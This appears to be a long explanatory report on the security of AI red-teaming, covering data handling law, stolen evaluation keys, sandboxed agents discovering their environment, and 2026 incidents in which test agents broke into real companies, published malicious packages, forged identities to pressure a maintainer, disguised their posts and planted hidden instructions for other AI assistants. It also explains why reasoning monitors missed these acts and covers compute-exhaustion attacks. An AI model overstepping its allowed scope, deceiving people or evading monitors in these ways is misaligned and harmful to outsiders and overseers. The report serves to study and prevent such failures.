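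Testers should also collect as little as possible. If the step that fetches records ignores access rights, two or three records are enough to prove it. Downloading 5,000 proves nothing more and leaves the tester with all of them to protect. Once the clinic has confirmed the fix, the team can delete any unmasked evidence, say within 14 days. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that evaluators have policies for storing, sending and retaining transcripts, and that contracts require them to destroy data.

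METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, came close to leaking confidential results in May 2026 (METR, 2026). It sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive: published data, unpublished results from public models, results from private models or containing hidden reasoning, and developers' trade secrets. METR's public website for viewing transcripts accepted database queries, and a bug allowed access to unpublished results. METR had intended the database to contain only results from public models, but some sensitive results had ended up there by accident.

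In the same period, attackers were probing METR's public systems with the help of AI agents. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried the exposed query tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or obtained private data. After a tip-off, METR switched off nearly all its public services, then restored the faulty tool a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

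METR's categories protected a result only if someone had filed it correctly. METR has since moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems, so a mistake in one should no longer expose the other. For the clinic, masking sensitive data as it is captured gives similar protection, because a misfiled log then contains little worth stealing.

### What the law requires when testers extract real personal data

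In the EU and the UK, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to testers who extract real personal data, because reading, recording and storing it all count as processing. Security testing has no general exemption, so the clinic needs a legal basis for the test, such as its legitimate interest in secure systems, and an additional ground for health data. A red team that works on the clinic's instructions needs a written contract that limits it to those instructions, as does any judge-model supplier that processes the data for the clinic. Further rules apply if the data leaves the country. Everyone involved must keep only the data that the purpose requires, and only for as long as the purpose requires it.

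If the exercise exposes patients' data to someone with no right to see it, the red team must tell the clinic without undue delay. The clinic then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk. If the risk is high, the clinic must normally tell the patients too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches, so EU teams should check which version is in force.

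Whether it counts as a breach when a tester sees a real record depends partly on what the clinic authorised. Either way, the clinic should search its older logs for the same pattern, because if the tester could read another patient's appointment, a real patient may already have done so.

Text extracted from a rented model's training data is harder to handle because it may concern people who have no connection with the clinic. Whoever decides to keep and use it becomes responsible for it, and must normally inform those people within a month unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In most cases, the team should note what type of data came out, tell the supplier securely and delete the text. The supplier may also have legal obligations. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, advised that a model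 trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.

UK law also makes it a crime to re-identify people in de-identified data without permission from the organisation responsible. Testers have a defence if they reasonably believed they were acting in the public interest, meant no harm, and told the regulator or that organisation promptly, within 72 hours where feasible.

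The US has no general federal privacy law. A clinic subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, needs a contract with any company that handles patient records on its behalf. The clinic must notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering it. Similar questions arise if a test agent collects data from an outside company's system, a danger raised by the 2026 incidents that Anthropic investigated.

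### Keys in the harness

The harness needs an API key, a password that lets software use a model and bills its usage to an account. In March 2026, someone stole one from METR. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR key and was protected by a Google login. An AI had written most of the researcher's app, and a bug in it silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days.

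METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key and set up a way to get back into the server. Over three weeks, they used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The developer had given METR the credits for free, and the key gave access only to public models.

METR failed to notice for several reasons. Its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens, and staff were used to seeing error messages about usage limits. Its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that those limits had blocked. Because METR wasn't paying, spending had no natural ceiling, and METR had no way to set a limit on that key. It has since added spending alerts where possible and now reviews the security of any app that a researcher wants to make public.

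The clinic's red team should have a separate key for each exercise. The key should work only for the models in the test, expire on the last day, and have a hard spending limit. If the team expects to spend $300, a limit of $500 leaves some room and caps the loss from theft. A separate key also makes alerts more useful, because any spending outside the planned runs is suspicious, while on a shared key a thief's requests can look like a colleague's experiment.

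The team should also keep keys in the part of the harness outside the sandbox, because an agent can't reveal a key it has no access to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that agents may one day try to reach this part by injecting instructions into the data it exchanges with the sandbox, so the team still needs the spending limit.

### What an agent can learn inside a sandbox

Agents can also find secrets other than keys. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an April 2026 experiment in which researchers placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. They blocked all outside network access except through internal relays to language models, then told the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

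The agent OpenClaw identified the institute from domain names in network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the settings. It identified the cloud provider from hardware and version details, and learned from its own configuration files how the institute routes requests to models. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which OpenClaw used to work out an accurate timeline of the institute's research.

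AISI tightened the sandbox after each round. It first added a relay that gave OpenClaw dummy keys and hid the institute's web addresses. OpenClaw went around the relay, connected directly to the services behind it and read the institute's name on their certificates. *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping* (Pignati, 2026) reports that AISI then forced all traffic through the relay. OpenClaw could still retrieve the list of models, so AISI restricted it to requests that generate text. By Pignati's account, OpenClaw had also decoded some real keys, but they were short-lived and gave very little access.

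The experiment shows what an agent can find when told to look. It doesn't measure how often agents would look unprompted, and OpenClaw did not send the information to an outsider. But many of AISI's tests require agents to use outside websites and tools. An agent might include an employee's name in a request to one of them, either through its own reasoning or because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so.

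An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently than in normal use, which makes the results less reliable. It might deliberately underperform to seem less capable. Removing every clue may not solve this, because an unusually empty environment can also look like a test.

Protecting the staff's identities is easier. The clinic's team can use random usernames and project names, hide lists of models and files that the test doesn't need, and search the sandbox for employees' names before the first run.

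### Access for outside evaluators

Sometimes the system being tested must itself be kept secret. According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because it could attack computer systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

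Fortune (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment. The company had not confirmed how the group got in.

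If the account is right, a contractor's permission and a predictable location were enough to gain access. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring a login for each named tester and checking that contractors use their accounts only for assigned work. They can also give outsiders less access, but this weakens the tests.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

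- **Level 1:** Evaluators can send prompts and read replies, including from versions of the model without safety training. They get basic information about the model.
- **Level 2:** Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, see the probability of each token, and read detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests.
- **Level 3:** Evaluators can inspect all of the model's internal calculations and get a detailed breakdown of its training data.

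Under the proposal, evaluators would also get at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to provide "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and the levels are the researchers' interpretation of that word.

Evaluators with more access to a model are less likely to miss or overstate a dangerous ability. If they can see token probabilities, they can also avoid collecting the thousands of samples that an extraction test otherwise needs. But these probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design, which developers treat as trade secrets. As a compromise, the developer's server could multiply the token probabilities and return only the result for the whole passage.

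Hurel and colleagues examined the developer's side of the problem for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They held three workshops with AI developers, evaluators and security specialists, and consulted 39 experts in all. The resulting access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. A high rating means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

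| Kind of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access continues after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Reading the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| The servers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

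The matrix is useful for choosing safeguards, but its ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They rate sending prompts and reading replies as one of the two least risky kinds of access overall. Yet the group that reached Mythos apparently could do only that, and Anthropic had restricted the model because of what a user could do with it. A developer therefore has to consider the model's capabilities as well as the kind of access.

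The matrix also has no rating for stolen credentials in the row that covers tools and API keys, although another table in the same paper links the two. METR lost an API key. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project, but the paper argues against blanket restrictions and makes developers responsible for all the technical controls. This leaves a gap, because both of METR's incidents began on systems that METR or its staff ran, where a developer can't switch on the safeguards. The paper also proposes a security check on evaluators before they get access, which would help close the gap.

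Handing over a copy of a model is the riskiest arrangement, because the developer can't take it back. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts that close automatically, and recording what the evaluators do. They believe developers could offer level 2 access today with these safeguards. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried level 3 access on a closed model.

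### Test questions that reach the web

Test prompts can leak when a team publishes them with its report or puts its harness in a public code repository. A model developer may later collect them from the web and train on them. The provider of the target or judge model may also train on the requests it receives, if its terms allow it. Future models can then score well because they have memorized the test, as happened with SWE-Bench Verified.

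In red teaming, contamination can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 20% of a team's 500 attack prompts succeed against a model. The team publishes 250 of the prompts, and the next version of the model learns to refuse those 250 but is otherwise no safer. The 250 private prompts still succeed 20% of the time, so the attack success rate on all 500 falls to 10%.

The team can detect whether a model was trained on the published prompts by scoring the published and private prompts separately. It should keep some prompts private, send them only to suppliers that agree not to train on them, and write new ones for each exercise. The public report can describe the types of attack and give a few examples. If the team publishes the full set, a canary string in the file helps developers find it and exclude it from training data.

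Agents can also find the answers during the test. NIST calls this "solution contamination", which means that the agent solves a task with information that the test's designers didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the real situation. For example, an agent with web access might look up a published solution. The score is then a poor measure of the skill the task was meant to test.

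*ReproBAIT* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build AI tools for biology. It keeps the hidden test data and the scoring software in a separate environment that the agent can't reach. The agent can use the network only to install approved software packages. The harness stops all of the agent's processes before scoring begins, so they can't keep improving the submission after time runs out. It also compares fingerprints of the submitted files from before and after scoring, and rejects any submission that has changed.

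A model may recognise a test question even when the answers are hidden. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) describes testing agents on a set of puzzle games with web search switched off and each game's name removed from every file, setting and reply the agent could see. The paper acknowledges that an agent might try to edit its own settings to switch search back on, and that a model could still recognise a game from its gameplay. A team that suspects the model recognises the games can test the agent on new, unpublished ones.

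## What happened when test agents reached real systems in 2026?

In July 2026 Anthropic and AISI each discovered that AI agents had attacked outsiders during security tests. OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed similar accidents over the next two months. The agents were supposed to attack invented targets, but some broke into real companies.

The best-documented cases began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The test system is often a cyber range, a simulated network with made-up machines, documents and employees. Developers use these tasks to learn before release how much a model could help a criminal. They usually switch off the classifiers, the filters that stop the public product from assisting with attacks, because these would hide what the model can do. Without them, safety depends more on the test's isolation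 from real systems. The agent also works alone for a long time, between 10 and 34 hours per run in the Anthropic cases.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations.

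All six used environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were connected to the internet. The prompt also put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Four of the six runs used the same scenario, in which Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke in through basic weaknesses. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considered the most serious effect of the three incidents. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and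 deleted records.

The clinic's red team could make the same mistake by calling its invented practice Riverside Surgery when a real Riverside Surgery has a website. Irregular normally checks for this, but it missed the domain, which was not widely known. A check can also go out of date if someone registers the name after the team has built the scenario.

In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It went to great lengths to do so, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's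 application. It stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time, although the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on July 27, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed either. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the incidents were hard to notice because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks anyway, so an ordinary security alarm would go off constantly.

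The July search also missed a case because the AI agents Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set from runs that turned out to have internet access. In August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, staff found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. This case brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

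### The same evaluator, other developers

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the cause was again a misconfiguration and a fictional name that matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in a real website, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was unfinished.

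A week later, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, made several changes inside a third party's systems, Cyber Daily reported. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed.

Irregular says that models from a few of its customers attacked the domain with the matching name, so a total of the victims in the separate disclosures would probably count that one more than once. The overlap also shows a risk of shared evaluators. An outside tester gives a developer a fresh view of its model, but if the developer's competitors use the same tester, one badly chosen name can cause an accident at all of them.

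The next case was Google's, in September. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing. In *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Kitson (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that the model guessed credentials for websites it took to be part of the test.

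### The AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 runs in late July. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. The prompt named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but gave no rules for using the internet.

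Agents took 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and left hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read them.

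The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Agents in separate runs also influenced one another. One agent left public GitHub messages for others working on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Runs in separate sandboxes can still communicate if they can all reach the same website.

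The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also suspended internal access to the most capable models. AISI took about three days to detect the activity because it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The alert came from a general system that happened to pick up the Tor traffic.

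AISI identified several causes besides internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt misled the agent into thinking it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts explain only part of the misbehaviour. AISI also acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

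By early August, Anthropic had paused its cybersecurity evaluations, AISI had paused those related to the incident, and Irregular had paused the ones OpenAI described. Irregular normally has 48 to 72 hours to test a model before release, so even a short pause could delay the release or leave the developer with fewer results to base the release on. All three organisations later tightened their controls.

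### Comparing the cases

The published details are uneven, and those on Meta are especially thin, so its row relies partly on Irregular's description of the shared scenario.

| Tests | Internet access | Instructions | Detection | Harm | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Open by mistake | Told they had no internet access; no limits on targets | Anthropic's own search, up to about seven months later | Stolen credentials and user data, deleted records, malicious software on 15 systems | First three organisations on July 27; the rest by September |
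| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Open by mistake | Told they had no internet access | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | Break-in at a real website and use of its credentials | Affected parties informed by August 4 |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Open by mistake | Attack an invented company at internal addresses | Irregular's review | Break-in at a third party and changes to its systems | Affected parties informed; public disclosure on August 5 |
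| AISI | Open on purpose | Targets and some exclusions listed; no rules for internet use | Security alert about three days after the activity began | None found; the maintainer rejected the malicious code | OpenAI on August 3; GitHub before publication on August 4 |

Anthropic's and AISI's figures for how often the agents went astray measure different things. Anthropic's figure is six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's is 10 out of 122, or about 1 in 12. The nearly 2,000-fold difference therefore doesn't show that AISI's tests were more dangerous.

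Anthropic's total is the number of runs it chose to search, so dividing the bad runs by it gives an arbitrary rate. BTW Media points out that the runs differ in model, configuration, date and opportunity to do harm, and calls the total the scope of a review. Anthropic's later search would lower the rate to about 1 in 69 million (seven bad runs in 481 million transcripts), although the same models had done the same things and Anthropic had found one more incident.

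AISI's 122 runs, by contrast, all used one of two difficult ranges, and every agent could go online. If Anthropic had run the scenario with the real company's name 200 times, the four bad runs would be a rate of 1 in 50. Anthropic looked for break-ins at real organisations, while AISI also counted lesser actions, such as registering accounts with outside services. The 10 runs AISI counted were not independent, because its agents reused what earlier ones had left on GitHub.

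Comparisons within AISI's test are somewhat more reliable. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safe because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 5% of runs has a 63% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

A low rate can also add up to a substantial risk when an evaluator runs many tests. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. If 1 run in 10,000 reaches a real system, a batch of 5,000 has about a 39% chance of at least one such accident.

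### Was it the test or the model?

In July Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told Claude that there was no internet access, and cyber ranges often contain realistic details, so Claude could mistake a real company's website for part of the test. On this view, Claude's mistake was reasonable and it was the test that needed fixing.

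Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. Anthropic had relied too heavily on Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in which Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever let Claude continue, and that Claude pursued its task recklessly.

In one experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the tool results from the model's PyPI run one at a time and judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly described its evidence that way only about 1% of the time. So the model could recognise a real system but seldom did so during the task.

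In another experiment, Anthropic restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, as often as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the server was on the public internet, the model always gave up its original route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

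The timing of instructions also mattered. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since reading it. A rule given at the start of a day-long run may therefore be much less effective by the end, though this extrapolates from a gap of only three steps.

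The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. The internal research model had stopped of its own accord, which looked more reassuring in July than it does now. It carried on attacking in most restarts of its run, so Anthropic suspects that the original outcome was lucky.

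AISI came to a similar conclusion about the GitHub attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made use of how agents handle long tasks. When a run becomes too long for the model to hold, the software replaces the earlier steps with a summary, and the model continues from that. The original summary had described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so it passed an early mistake to the later stages as fact.

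The researchers removed those words and added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with another model simulating the internet so no one could be harmed. After about four clarifications, the model usually answered correctly when asked whether the attack was harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers added a section to the summary explicitly ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

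The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Random errors would have supported both conclusions, so the pattern is good evidence of bias, but weaker evidence of its cause. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they didn't have access to the training process.

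AISI tested whether other models would do the same by running eight of them through 100 simulated scenarios in which the agent had already failed several times to solve a hacking challenge. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason for not trying, taken from its written reasoning in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it didn't |
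|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models got zeros for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was wrong or outside its task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have gone ahead with the attack.

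Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do to a real project.

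The rates also depend on the scenario and on which actions count. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI's figures were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5's rate was well above those of the newer Anthropic models in both tests, and that ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

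The two explanations are compatible, because the operational failure exposed outsiders to the agents and the model's behaviour largely determined what happened to them. Anthropic still holds that its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, which seems right, since a model can't attack a company it can't reach. But an open connection doesn't explain why one model forged identities to deceive a maintainer while five others, in the same ranges with the same access, left outsiders alone.

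Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A red team that uses a judge model to find accidents in its transcripts could miss them for the same reason. The network log would still record the agent's contact with a real server. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably.

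### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical in tests. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without access may underestimate what a model could do for them. AISI had opened its ranges to the internet for much the same reason. A developer that released a dangerous model after it passed an unrealistically easy test would put far more people at risk than a test does.

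That argument can't justify the Irregular incidents, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both told their models that they were offline. The access added nothing the developers had planned to measure. The argument is a better defence of AISI's decision, but AISI's stated purpose was to let agents fetch tools, which didn't require letting them open accounts or write to strangers. An evaluator can allow approved downloads and block the rest, much as the biology benchmark ReproBAIT does.

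Restricting an agent's access can make a test less informative. An agent that can't search freely may miss a technique that a criminal would have found in minutes, and the evaluators may not know what they have missed. Some skills, such as talking a stranger into running a program, are also hard to measure convincingly with simulated people. Trying them on real people without their consent isn't acceptable, however informative the result.

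More realistic simulations would help, but they also make it harder for an agent to tell a real company from a simulated one. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff who want it must justify it.

### How far can outsiders trust the accounts?

The incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The agents at Irregular mostly got in through weak passwords and similar lapses, which would do little to show off the models' power. Anthropic's September assessment was also considerably less flattering than its first report.

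Irregular's account deserves more criticism. Irregular openly acknowledges the name clash and the difficulty of finding one real attack among thousands of simulated ones. But it attributes the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular focuses on the matching domain and doesn't describe the package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets. It also doesn't say how many runs or customers were affected.

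The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular emphasises that it gave the models the target's internal addresses and that nobody told them to attack the real domain. Anthropic reports that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because giving an agent the target's address does not forbid it to look elsewhere. Irregular also sees nothing particularly notable in how any one model behaved, since most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. That is a fair point about the models' skill, but Anthropic's experiments found large differences in how readily models attack a system that appears to be real.

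Irregular's account adequately explains the name clash, but it is not an adequate record of everything that went wrong in Irregular's environments. Irregular was still auditing its tests when it published, and customer confidentiality may have limited what it could disclose.

Developers also differ in how much responsibility they accept. Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's misconfiguration. Two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning the company's own safeguards, containment and detection, and its rules for approving tests with reduced protections. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is the more useful attitude for a company that hires testers. If the clinic's records leaked, for example, its patients would probably not care which contractor had configured the network.

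METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The initial eight-week agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is giving METR its transcripts for a separate review. Until METR publishes its findings, almost all the detailed evidence comes from organisations that built the models or ran the tests. The October analyses from AISI and Anthropic agree closely, but the two organisations shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so this is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

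## How can a few requests exhaust an AI system's capacity or budget?

A few short questions can make the clinic's assistant keep other patients waiting or leave the clinic with a large bill, even if no records leak and no one else's system is affected. A patient might send a short question that takes 20 times the usual amount of computing, and a limit on the number of messages would not stop it because it counts as only one.

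### What a request costs

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the input, processing the tokens in parallel. It then writes the output one token at a time, and each output token needs its own pass through the model. Output therefore takes much more machine time per token than input, which is why Anthropic charges five times as much for it on Claude Opus 5.5. Suppliers normally bill a model's written reasoning as output too, even if they hide it from the user. The price of a request is roughly:

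input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

The server also needs memory. It keeps intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far in a key–value cache, which the model reads each time it writes a token. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, note that the time per output token therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. The request occupies its memory until the reply is complete. If a long reply becomes ten times longer, its cache grows to about ten times the size and the server holds it for at least ten times as long. Once the memory is full, other requests have to wait, even if the processors could handle them.

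Long inputs are expensive too. If a broad question makes the clinic's assistant fetch 200,000 tokens of records, reading them on Opus 5.5 costs 80 cents, compared with 1.2 cents for the usual 3,000 tokens.

### Why it isn't enough to count requests

The amplification factor is the computing cost of an attacking request divided by that of an ordinary one. If a share p of all requests has an amplification factor of A, the average work per request, compared with normal traffic, is:

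1 + p(A − 1)

If 1% of requests are attacks that each require 50 times the normal amount of work, the average work per request rises to 1.49 times normal, even if the total number of requests stays the same. A server that was running at 80% of its capacity now receives 0.8 × 1.49 = 1.19 times the work it can do. Each hour of this traffic adds more than 11 minutes of unfinished work, so the queue grows until users give up or the server rejects requests. The server would reach full capacity if just 0.51% of requests were attacks.

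Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect on one copy of a model, running on eight graphics processors and answering requests in order of arrival. They started with 100 short factual questions and replaced some with prompts designed to cause very long reasoning. With replies capped at 32,000 tokens, these prompts took 20.7% of the computing time when they made up 1% of requests. At 10% of requests, they took 64.3%, and the server answered half as many ordinary questions per minute.

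The result for 1% implies an amplification factor of about 26, enough to bring a server at 80% load almost exactly to its limit. This figure is rough because 1% of 100 requests is a single request. The results for 10% also aren't quite consistent, since ordinary throughput should have fallen by about 64% if attacks took 64% of the time. Commercial servers work on many requests at once, and their ordinary traffic includes harder questions, which would make the factor smaller.

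The clinic might allow each patient 100 messages a day. At 1.6 cents each, 100 ordinary messages cost $1.60. If each message instead produced 18,759 output tokens, the average for one version of Liu and colleagues' attack, 100 messages would cost about $39.

### How an agent's history adds up

An agent's software normally resends the whole history at each turn, as a chatbot's does with each message. If every turn adds k tokens, the model reads k tokens on the first turn, 2k on the second, and so on. Over T turns, it reads:

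k + 2k + … + Tk = k × T(T + 1)/2

If each of 100 turns adds 2,000 tokens and the model processes the whole history again every turn, it processes 10.1 million tokens in total, although the final history is only 200,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of turns would about quadruple the total. The total keeps growing this way until the history no longer fits into the model's input, or until the software replaces old steps with a summary, as it did in AISI's long runs.

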